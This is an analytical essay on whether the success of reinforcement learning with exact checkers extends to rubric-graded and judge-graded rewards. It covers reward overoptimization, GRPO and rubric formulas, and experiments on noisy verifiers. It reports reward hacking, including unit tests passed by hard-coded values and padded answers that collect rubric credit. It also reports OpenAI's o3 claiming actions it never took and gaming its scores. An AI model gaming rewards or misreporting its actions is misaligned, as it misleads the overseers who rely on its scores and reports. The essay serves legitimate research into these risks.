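# Does optimism from exactly checkable tasks carry over to rubric-graded and open-ended agent objectives?

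## What is the optimism about exact checkers, and what must hold for it to carry over?

In reinforcement learning, a program or a person scores a computer system's behaviour, and the training procedure changes the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a huge collection of documents. It pushes the model toward responses that people prefer or that are correct.

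A lot depends on how the model's work is scored. In mathematics, a short program can compare the model's final answer with the known one, and in programming, it can run the model's code against tests. No such program exists for a legal memo or advice to a patient, so developers rely on a list of criteria, a second language model acting as judge, or a test that covers only part of the job.

Training on mathematics and code has brought large gains since late 2024, apparently without the models getting worse at those tasks as training went on. In earlier training against learned scores, the score kept rising beyond a certain point while the responses got worse. Some people take the newer results as a sign that optimizing hard against an imperfect score is safer than it once looked. It is still unclear whether the same good results extend to rubrics, judges and the long tasks that AI agents now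 carry out.

### How the training works

The model being trained is called the policy, usually written π. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. The reward is the number that a response receives. Designers want true quality but can rarely express it as a number, so they train the policy to maximize a substitute, called a proxy reward.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. The reward model then supplies the proxy reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an exact checker, a rule or program that decides whether the response is correct. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a simple example in which the prompt asks for the sum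 of all primes below 20. The response ends with a number in a box, which a pattern match extracts, and the reward is 1 if the number equals 77 and 0 otherwise. The reasoning before the box does not affect the reward.

"Exact" describes what a checker is meant to be, but real checkers have gaps. For code, the usual checker is a set of unit tests, which run the program on known inputs. In Lambert's example, a function for Fibonacci numbers must return 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. A function that only stored those three values would also get the full reward.

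The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with an update rule called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. In outline it works like this:

1. Take one prompt and sample a group of responses from the current policy, say eight.
2. Score them all. Suppose two are right and receive 1, and six are wrong and receive 0.
3. Subtract the group's average (0.25) from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation (0.43). Each right response now has an "advantage" of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58.
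4. Change the policy's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so, with a cap on the size of any single change.
5. Repeat with other prompts, and return to the same prompts later.

The checker scores the responses, and the group provides the baseline for comparing them, which older methods got from a separate network. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) is therefore a little loose in describing this as the model scoring its own attempts. If all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The update uses only the score, so a wrong answer that the checker accepts changes the weights exactly as a right one would.

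Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far training has moved the policy. It is the average of log π(response) − log π_init(response) over responses sampled from the trained policy π, where π_init is the policy before training. It is zero if nothing has changed. For comparison, a simpler form of optimization called best-of-n samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Many training set-ups subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

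### The rise and fall of 2022

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) measures this effect in language models. Detecting a fall in true quality requires measuring it throughout training, and human judgements are expensive. The researchers therefore replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score during training.

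The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, and the name for that last stretch, where the proxy still climbs while true quality drops, is overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL.

R is zero at the start by definition. Roughly, α sets how fast true reward improves, and β sets how strongly overoptimization reduces that improvement. The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, chosen only for easy arithmetic, the slope is zero when log d = 1, so true reward peaks at d = e ≈ 2.72. True reward falls back to zero when log d = 2.

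| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

At a KL divergence of 55, the policy has lost all its gains, and beyond that it is worse than before training, even though its proxy score is higher than ever.

The formula is very sensitive to β. Halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to about 403 and raises its height from 1.36 to about 5. In the experiments, β decreased smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, while α could be held constant across sizes. This is encouraging for anyone using a large judge, but for any β above zero the formula still peaks and then falls.

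Fresh labels also help. Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that retraining the reward model k times during training raises the final score by βd log k. In the example above, four rounds let the policy move four times as far before the peak and gain four times as much. A KL penalty helped less. It made training settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their settings.

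Gao and colleagues also asked why the gold score falls at all. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent random noise, selecting on the proxy selects partly for noise, so only a fraction of the apparent gain is real. When both follow a normal distribution, that fraction is Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)), which is half when the variances are equal. More optimization still yields more true quality in this case, so noise of this sort cannot make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the policy's responses moving outside the range covered by the reward model's training data, where the link between proxy and truth weakens. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers far past the point where length helps.

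The experiment is limited to one set of tasks and two policy sizes (both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence), and the fitted curve is wrong near the origin, where its slope is infinite. The gold model is a stand-in for human preferences, and the experiment doesn't measure any gap between its scores and what people want. The policies were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might no longer hold once policies could.

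### Why exact checkers seemed to escape

A rule that compares a number with 77 has no training data, so a policy cannot produce responses unlike the ones it was trained on. The comparison still works if the response mixes three languages. The reward also has a maximum, so once the answer is right, a longer or more flattering version earns nothing extra. These two properties seem to explain most of the optimism about exact checkers.

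*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning with two rule-based rewards. One scored accuracy, using answer matching or test cases, and the other scored whether the reasoning and answer were in the required format. The company chose not to use neural reward models for R1-Zero because of the added cost and the risk of reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task better. Lambert's textbook similarly says that most such set-ups go without a learned reward model "because the models are robust to over-optimization in these domains". He also notes that ordinary fine-tuning on example answers passes over its data once or twice, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can pass over the same few data points hundreds or thousands of times.

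The best-known commentator on the subject is Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Willison's weblog (2026) collects many of his remarks. In August 2024, before the first of these models, Karpathy was pessimistic. In a passage Willison quotes, he wrote that developers could not run RLHF for long because the model soon learned to game the reward model. He also asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarizing an article or telling a joke.

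Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published in December 2025, credits RLVR with most of the year's progress in capability. He argues that its "objective (non-gameable) reward functions" permit much longer optimization. A month earlier, in *Verifiability*, he had given a general rule for which tasks suit this kind of training. The model must be able to start over (resettable) and make a great many attempts (efficient), and an automated process must be able to score each attempt (rewardable). Tasks that fail this test must improve by imitation, or by generalization with "fingers crossed".

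In April 2026, Karpathy loosened the boundary. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) suggests that almost everything can become verifiable to some degree, and that even for writing, a council of language-model judges could produce something reasonable. The source reproduces a public conversation in a transcript tidied up by a language model. He moves from exact checkers to soft rewards (rewards from a rubric, a judge or a partial test) in a couple of sentences and gives no evidence, though he had already described a judge-trained run that failed. Saying that judges can produce "something reasonable" is also a much weaker claim than saying that a reward is "non-gameable".

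Lambert had given a less tidy picture a year before, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, an essay of April 2025 for his newsletter. OpenAI's o3 was a reasoning model that its developers had also trained to use tools such as web search. Lambert argued that overoptimization had come back with it in a new form, and he distinguished three kinds by era:

- In reinforcement learning for control, such as simulated robots, the environments were brittle. His own example is a simulated half-cheetah that was supposed to learn to run and instead cartwheeled forward at top speed.
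- In RLHF the reward functions were bad, and too much training left models repeating random tokens and gibberish.
- In RLVR, training makes models very effective and also stranger. Outcomes do not get worse, in his account; the models' language and their explanations of themselves do.

Lambert's evidence for the third kind came from other people's tests. The research group Transluce had found o3 claiming actions that it never took, and METR, which evaluates AI systems, had noted its propensity to "hack" its scores. Lambert suggested that o3 may have invented actions because training rewarded successful tool calls and a checker occasionally accepted a fake call as real. He also guessed that OpenAI had made heavy use of language-model judges or other "softer verifiers" alongside the checks on mathematics and code. If it did, o3's behavior is an early warning about soft rewards; otherwise, it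 is evidence against exact checkers themselves. OpenAI had not published enough to settle this, so o3 is weak evidence either way. Lambert's textbook, in a chapter that covers models up to December 2025, still describes models as robust in mathematics and code, which is consistent with the view that these problems begin when checking is less exact.

### The inference and its premises

The optimistic case rarely appears as a full argument. Written out, it needs three premises:

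1. Training runs against exact checkers show no fall in true quality, even under very heavy optimization.
2. Soft rewards resemble exact checkers in whatever respect prevents the fall.
3. Soft rewards can capture the goals that people have in the real world.

If all three hold, developers can use rubrics, judges and partial tests to optimize hard for real-world goals, and expect true quality to keep rising.

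The claim that true quality does not fall in exact-checker runs is well supported if "true quality" means getting the answer right, but shakier if it means everything a user cares about. The abstract of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, and DeepSeek added training stages to fix this. The reward had covered correctness but not readability. Karpathy made a similar complaint about code in his April 2026 conversation. Agents' programs work, but he often finds them bloated, brittle and full of copied code, and he suspects that the training has no reward for taste, or not a good enough one.

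Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, go further and question the size of the gains. They find that several celebrated improvements shrink or vanish once the untrained model gets as many attempts as the trained one and the test questions are free of contamination from training data. They also report that trained models decline to answer far less often. On a set of factual questions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 unanswered, a version fine-tuned only on example outputs from DeepSeek's R1 left 76, and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63. Most of the drop can therefore be explained without reinforcement learning. Accuracy was flat at about 17% on the questions that the original and reinforcement-learning versions both attempted. R1 itself left 81 questions unanswered, against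 480 for its predecessor V3, but on shared questions its accuracy was higher (34.6% against 27.5%) and its stated confidence was more accurate. These costs and measurement problems differ from the 2022 curve, in which performance on the trained task itself declines.

More fundamentally, the good record on exactly checkable tasks is weak evidence for optimism about other objectives. When the proxy nearly matches the target, raising the proxy also raises quality, however heavily it is optimized. Such runs show that heavy optimization does no harm when the reward is almost right. Optimists want to claim that it does little harm when the reward is somewhat wrong, and testing that requires runs with a known gap between reward and target. The most informative cases from mathematics and code are therefore those with flawed checkers, such as a test suite with holes that a policy could have exploited.

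Most of the dispute is over whether soft rewards share the property that makes exact checkers safe. If exact checkers are safe because they weren't trained on data, a language-model judge lacks that protection. It is a learned network, like the reward models of 2022, and unfamiliar responses can mislead it. If they are safe because they rarely err, a good judge with a detailed rubric might come close. If they are safe because the policy can't find their errors, a low average error rate isn't much protection for a judge, since training searches for responses that score too high. And if they are safe because the reward is capped, a rubric of yes-or-no items shares that feature to some extent. Size favors the optimists, because today's judges are far larger than the 3-billion-parameter proxies of 2022, and β fell with size. Whether it falls far enough is an empirical question, and controlled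 runs with rubric rewards have begun to measure the curves.

Even if every judge applied its rubric perfectly, it would still be unclear whether soft rewards can capture real-world goals. Gao and colleagues distinguish two gaps that a policy can exploit. They measured the gap between the proxy and the labels, but their set-up could not show the gap between the labels and what people intend. As an example of the second gap, they mention people choosing an option that only appears to match their intent. A flawless judge whose rubric omits something important has the same problem, and its scores would not reveal the omission.

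People often confuse this inference with the claim that skills learned in mathematics and code carry over to other work. Lambert reports that the improvements do generalize to some domains absent from training. The studies that Tu and colleagues review disagree. Some find that RLVR mostly makes a model better at selecting answers it could already produce, since the same model without RLVR catches up when it gets enough attempts. Others find that RLVR produces solutions the original model never reaches, however many times it is sampled, and one cross-domain study found that models improved meaningfully in areas with little pretraining coverage, such as logic and simulation, when they were trained in those areas.

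That debate concerns a model that is trained on exact rewards and then used on other tasks. This training involves no soft reward, so it cannot overoptimize one. The model could generalize very well even if training against a judge would eventually make actual performance fall, or the reverse. The distinction matters in practice because a developer who trusted generalization completely could train only on mathematics and code, without ever using a rubric. At the end of 2025, Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, still described RLVR as mainly a method for those two domains, and he expected the next step to be rewarding a model's explanations as well as its final answers.

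## What replaces the exact checker in open-ended work?

When no program can check whether a response is right, developers usually have a second language model, the training judge, grade each response, and they use the grade as the reward. The rest of the training loop stays the same. Substitutes for an exact checker differ in how much the designers decide in advance rather than leave to the judge.

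### From a known answer to a bare preference

The most reliable substitute for an exact checker is a language model that judges whether a response agrees with a known answer. One published training question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and its reference answer is one sentence saying ethanol. A string comparison would reject almost every correct response, because the same fact can be phrased in many ways. A language model can usually recognize the fact, and it has only one narrow question to answer. The reward becomes more subjective if the judge instead rates, from 1 to 10, how well a response compares with the reference. A good answer to a medical question may be longer than the reference or stress different points, and the judge has to decide which differences matter.

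A rubric splits quality into a list of criteria, usually specific to one prompt, and the judge decides each one separately. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a rubric atomic when every criterion is a yes-or-no proposition, and analytic when the judge scores several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, on a scale. Atomic criteria leave less to the judge's discretion because the judge only has to decide, for example, whether a response mentions a side effect, not how well it covers side effects. Some criteria don't need a judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a system for questions about images that first identifies the criteria a program can check. For those, a language model extracts the relevant part of the response and the program decides, while the remaining criteria go to a judge.

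In holistic scoring, the judge has no list of criteria. It reads the prompt and the response and gives one number, often from 1 to 10, without a specified difference between a 6 and a 7. Wolfe's newsletter overview of deep-learning research, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, notes that judges tend to favor longer responses and can cluster their scores in one part of the scale. Under GRPO, if every response in a group gets a 7, all their advantages are zero and the group provides no reward signal for training.

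With a pairwise preference, the judge needs no scale either. It sees two responses and picks the better one. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, turn these choices into a reward by comparing every response in a group with every other. In a group of G responses, response i receives

R_i = (number of other responses that i beats) / (G − 1).

A response that beats five of the other seven in a group of eight gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. This separates responses that would all have received the same score of 7. But the best of eight poor stories gets the same reward as the best of eight excellent ones. If every comparison has exactly one winner, the average reward in a group is always one half, so developers can't use it to tell whether the policy is improving.

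These forms can be combined. Motwani and colleagues ask for a preference under one criterion at a time. *Open Rubric System* (2026) also compares responses in pairs, under criteria that adapt to the case, on the grounds that scoring responses one at a time limits how finely a judge can distinguish them and leaves the reward open to gaming. Both papers treat pairwise comparison, the softest form, as harder to exploit than an absolute score, so the order from reference answer to preference ranks the forms by how much discretion the judge has, not by how safe they are. Developers use the same tools for long agent tasks, where one score has to cover many intermediate decisions.

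### How a rubric becomes a reward

The standard rubric reward comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. It works like this:

1. Before training, a person or a language model writes k criteria for the prompt x and gives each one a weight w_j.
2. During training, the judge reads a response y and decides whether it meets each criterion. The verdict c_j(x, y) is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
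3. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the response meets and divides by the sum of all the weights:

r(x, y) = Σ w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j

4. The result goes into GRPO as the reward.

The division makes prompts comparable, so that a perfect response earns 1 whether its rubric has seven items or twenty.

Many rubrics also list mistakes to avoid and give them negative weights, which can push the formula's result above its supposed maximum of 1. With weights of 5, 3, 2 and −2, the denominator is 8, so a response that meets the three positive criteria and avoids the mistake scores 10/8. Gunjal and colleagues solve this by rewording "makes the mistake", at −2, as "avoids the mistake", at +2, so the weights sum to 12. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which applies rubric rewards to essay scoring, requires every weight to be positive.

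A criterion's wording has to match the sign of its weight, and this is easy to get wrong. In one sample rubric from *Rubrics as Rewards*, a medical pitfall with weight −1 begins "Does not mention the risks", so an answer that meets it should lose credit. The pitfall in the boric acid rubric also has weight −1, but it says what the answer must not do. An answer meets it by avoiding the mistake, and the formula would lower that answer's score unless someone changed the sign.

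Here is a simplified version of the boric acid rubric with the weights above, applied to two invented responses:

| Criterion | Weight | Short response | Padded response |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol | 5 | yes | yes |
| Explains this by polarity | 3 | yes | yes |
| Gives a further example | 2 | no | yes |
| Avoids treating boric acid as ionic | 2 (was −2) | yes | yes |
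| Reward | | 10/12 ≈ 0.83 | 12/12 = 1 |

The padded response runs to two pages and gives several correct examples, but it also claims that ethanol boils at 100 °C, although it boils at about 78 °C. Because no criterion mentions boiling points, the judge can get all four verdicts right and still give this response a perfect score.

GRPO then magnifies the difference. Suppose half of a group of eight gives the short response and half the padded one. The mean is 11/12 and the standard deviation 1/12, so the padded responses get an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1. Cutting the third criterion's weight from 2 to 0.2 would change nothing here, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. A small weight keeps a criterion in its place only when the responses also differ on something heavier. (Motwani and colleagues use a variant of GRPO that skips the division, and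 there a light criterion does have a light effect.)

Something similar seems to happen in real training. In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the weighted sum and found that this reward encouraged overly long responses that collected partial credit instead of solving the problem.

### The Rubrics as Rewards experiments

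Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts from public datasets. They gave each question and its reference answer to a language model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science), which wrote a rubric averaging 7.5 items and labeled each item essential, important, optional or pitfall.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, using GRPO with 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. They tried two ways of combining the criteria. Explicit aggregation uses the formula above, with weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which they phrased positively. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. For comparison, they also trained policies on a holistic rating without a rubric,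 on a rating against the reference answer, and on four generic criteria that stayed the same for every prompt.

Implicit aggregation, in which a judge reads the rubric and gives one holistic score, did best overall. The formula doesn't quite describe this method, because no program adds up weights. Explicit aggregation is easier to interpret, but Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle and hard to tune.

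The medical policies were tested on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. The implicit rubric reward improved scores over the holistic rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. Its gains over the rating against a reference answer were small but consistent. The generic criteria did worse than the prompt-specific ones.

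A second experiment separates the ingredients. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Holistic rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric from a model that did not see a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by humans | 34.8% |
| Rubric from a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |

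The best rubric beats the holistic rating by 12 points, but adding a reference answer to the holistic rating gains 7.8 of those points without a rubric. A rubric written by a model without access to a reference is only 0.3 points ahead of the rating with a reference, although Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric variant as significantly better. Much of the benefit therefore depends on someone already having a good answer. But model-written rubrics with a reference did about as well as human ones, so where good answers exist, people don't need to write the rubrics themselves.

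In another comparison on the same benchmark, removing the penalties for mistakes made no measurable difference, with a score of 37.2% either way. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models writing rubrics are poor at predicting which mistakes matter. Rubrics helped weak judges. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. The pattern is uneven, though, as a judge twice that size showed almost no difference (25.0% against 24.9%).

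These experiments show that training with rubrics can teach a model useful things, but two features of the set-up limit what the gains can show about optimization. First, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the HealthBench test, so a habit that it scored highly in training could also have raised the test score, even under physicians' criteria. GPQA-Diamond largely avoids this problem because it has an answer key. Second, the runs applied little optimization pressure. With 300 steps and a batch size of 96, training covered the 20,000 prompts at most about one and a half times, far fewer passes than runs with exact checkers can make.

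### Exact checking as a special case

*Rubrics as Rewards* formally remarks that RLVR is a special case of its method. When k = 1, w_1 = 1, and c_1 is an exact check, such as whether the response's answer matches the known one, the sum has a single term. The reward is then 1 if the check passes and 0 otherwise, as in mathematics.

The remark is correct and useful in practice, since a developer can use one training program for both kinds of prompt, or put exact checks and judged criteria in the same rubric. Exact checks have stayed reliable under heavy optimization, but that doesn't imply that rubrics in general will, because exact checks are only a special case of rubrics.

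The formula only describes how to add up verdicts, but the good record of exact checking depends on the quality of the verdicts themselves. The formula applies just as well if c_1 is "the judge finds this response good". Gunjal and colleagues also mention that c_j could be a continuous score instead of a yes or no, which makes the reward models of 2022 special cases too, once their scores are rescaled to between 0 and 1. The same formula covers rewards that held up and rewards that led to overoptimization, so a reward's fitting the formula is no evidence that it is safe.

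The remark also covers only the explicit version. In the implicit version, which performed best, the judge still gives the final rating even if every criterion on its list is exactly checkable.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* gives a more informative reduction to ordinary RLVR because it specifies what does the checking. If every criterion is verifiable, a program issues every verdict, and the system differs from ordinary RLVR only in using a language model to extract the relevant text. For the other criteria, the paper distinguishes between grading a fixed set of responses, where a judge's errors only add noise, and training, where any systematic error becomes an incentive for the policy. The formula does not show this difference. The criteria can also be flawed, so *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats rubric rewards as proxy objectives,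 however structured they are.

### The best evidence for soft rewards

The strongest evidence for soft rewards comes from results graded by someone or something other than a language-model judge. Creative writing is a good test because it has no answer key. Motwani and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short fiction, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge and introducing the criteria one at a time. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories. They preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

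Motwani and colleagues attribute this to a gap between generation and verification, meaning that a model can recognize a good story more easily than it can write one. They tested this before any training by having the model pick the best of several stories it had written. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, preferred the picks to single attempts more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one. If this holds generally, judges should improve along with the policies they grade, which is perhaps the best theoretical reason for optimism about soft rewards.

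The annotators did not compare this method with ordinary rubric training, so that comparison depends on language-model judges. On a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-5.2 preferred the model trained with this method to the original in 69.3% of cases, Claude 4.5 Opus in 59.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 65.4%. For a model trained on a fixed rubric in the style of Gunjal and colleagues, the corresponding figures were 61.1%, 51.7% and 53.9%. The form of the question also affected the result, since Claude preferred stories from the model trained with this method in direct comparisons but gave them a slightly lower rubric score than the original's (40.0 against 40.8).

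In medicine, the same method improved HealthBench scores by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the fixed rubric and 13.5% for prompt-specific rubrics. A language model applied the physicians' criteria here too. The method used only 13 general criteria, but Motwani and colleagues built them from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the training criteria were unusually close to the test. The improvement therefore doesn't clearly contradict the poor results for generic criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

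For instruction following, Wolfe describes a system called Rubicon, which trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on only about 5,000 examples. The model's average score rose by 5.2 percentage points across benchmarks of instruction following, emotional intelligence and writing. Wolfe reports these as benchmark results, not as human preferences. Rubicon's developers found that training only on instruction-following rubrics made the model less creative, while training only on creativity and empathy rubrics made it worse at following instructions, so they trained in stages. Chen, Han and colleagues report that another project, which turned each instruction into a checklist, used the only method that improved results on every benchmark tested. Rubrics suit instruction following because the user has already stated many of the criteria. Wolfe notes that a rubric-based reward model helped most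 with explicit requirements like these and less with subjective ones.

The most direct evidence for combining exact and soft rewards comes from Chen, Lin and colleagues. They divided a large set of science questions into those that a rule can check and open-ended ones, for which OpenAI's o3 wrote rubrics. Their own rubric reward adds one item to the weighted sum, whether the final answer agrees with the reference, and gives it a dominant weight. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model served as the training judge. They compared several rewards from the same starting model, testing on GPQA-Diamond and on GPQA-General, a version of it without the answer options:

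| Reward | Training questions | GPQA-Diamond | GPQA-General |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.5 | 16.3 |
| Exact checker | 100,000 exact | 52.4 | 20.8 |
| Single yes-or-no verdict from a model | 100,000 open | 42.7 | 9.8 |
| Weighted rubric, as in Gunjal and colleagues | 100,000 open | 48.7 | 18.7 |
| Rubric with final-answer item | 100,000 open | 50.8 | 23.6 |
| Exact checker and rubric together | 100,000 exact, 53,000 open | 54.2 | 24.9 |

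The mixture scored highest on both tests. On GPQA-Diamond, which is graded against an answer key, it beat exact checking alone by 1.8 points. However, the mixed run used about 50% more questions than the others, so some of its lead may come from the extra data. The paper's figures for GPQA-General also conflict. Another table lists what appears to be the same starting model at 24.6, with a gain of 5.8 points after exact-only training, which would put exact checking ahead of the mixture. The GPQA-Diamond result is therefore safer to rely on.

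These questions are also less open-ended than writing a memo or a story. Each has a reference answer, typically short, and agreement with it dominates the reward. The finding supports adding rubrics to free-form questions that have a right answer, but it provides little evidence about work that has none. The survey by Chen, Han and colleagues repeats the claim that the mixture beats either signal alone, but it appears to cite this same study, so it adds no independent support.

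*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) is a second example, from mathematics, and uses a learned reward model instead of a rubric. On problems that are hard to verify, its combination of exact checker and reward model scored 56.5, compared with 54.0 for General Reasoner, an existing model trained on questions from many fields. Naively combining the two signals did not perform well and, according to the paper, can dilute the benefits of both and destabilize training.

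## How much error can a reward carry before training turns harmful?

Judges, rubrics and test suites all make mistakes. If training tolerated a lot of error, a soft reward wouldn't have to be as accurate as an exact checker, and the good record in mathematics and code might extend to open-ended work. The best theoretical case for this optimism is a mathematical argument that training does tolerate a lot of error. The argument holds when a checker's mistakes are spread evenly over wrong answers, but it can fail badly when they are concentrated on one kind of wrong answer.

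### Youden's index

The argument comes from Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*. It uses a statistic called Youden's index,

J = TPR − FPR,

where the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that the checker accepts and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A perfect checker has J = 1. A checker that accepts answers at random has J = 0, and J is negative if wrong answers pass more often than right ones.

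Suppose the policy answers a prompt wrongly with probability p. The average reward is then

q = (1 − p)·TPR + p·FPR = TPR − Jp.

A right answer earns TPR on average, which is Jp above the group's average. A wrong answer earns FPR, which is J(1 − p) below it. The difference is J, whatever the value of p. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so right answers have an average advantage J/σ higher than wrong ones. Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for how p changes during training:

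dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines whether wrong answers become rarer. If J is positive, p falls toward zero, and the checker's errors only affect how long that takes, which the paper summarizes as "rate, not fate". With J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker.

The equation is closely related to the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a type of organism spreads if its fitness is above the population's average. In training, the types are different ways of answering the prompt, and their fitness depends on how often the checker accepts them. The same mathematics also implies that, among right answers, the method most common at the start crowds out the others. As wrong answers become rarer, they spread more evenly across different mistakes, so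 no single mistake takes over.

By this standard, many soft rewards are good enough. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a language-model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a mathematics benchmark, so J ≈ 0.50. It also cites a weak judge applying medical rubrics, with error rates of 10.3% and 6.8%, so J ≈ 0.83.

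Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each program against its tests and then randomly changed some of the verdicts. For each setting, they did five training runs of 1,410 steps without a KL penalty. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved after training |
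|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model improved even with a checker that accepted 70% of wrong programs, and it collapsed when J was only slightly negative. These results support the claim that the sign of J determines whether training helps or harms the model. They don't show that noisy training eventually catches up, because the noisy runs were still behind when they ended, and the paper includes no prediction of where longer runs would end up.

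The two runs with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The paper connects this to its formulas for the last stage of training, but those formulas favor the checker that never rejects a right answer, and that checker did worse. σ may explain the result better. With 87% of answers wrong at the start, σ is about 0.44 for the checker with false positives and 0.19 for the other, and a larger σ weakens each update.

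Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance on short Python problems. Each time a prompt came up, they reversed all its test results with a fixed probability. At 20% (J = 0.6), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model still finished within one point of the 89.0 it reached with correct results, though the confidence interval extends to a loss of 2.9 points. At 40%, performance dropped substantially. They also replaced the test results with a language model's predictions of whether each test would pass. The best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0 for real tests. Each judge had a single run.

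Even when errors are random, J doesn't fully determine how training turns out. With a KL penalty, training settles where the penalty and the reward balance, so a noisier reward generally leaves more wrong answers, however long training runs. Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

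### A test suite with real holes

Randomly flipping rewards is a poor model of a test suite's errors, because tests that miss a bug miss it every time, so the same wrong program always earns the reward. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied errors of this kind in a benchmark that developers train on, and registered the main predictions before collecting the data.

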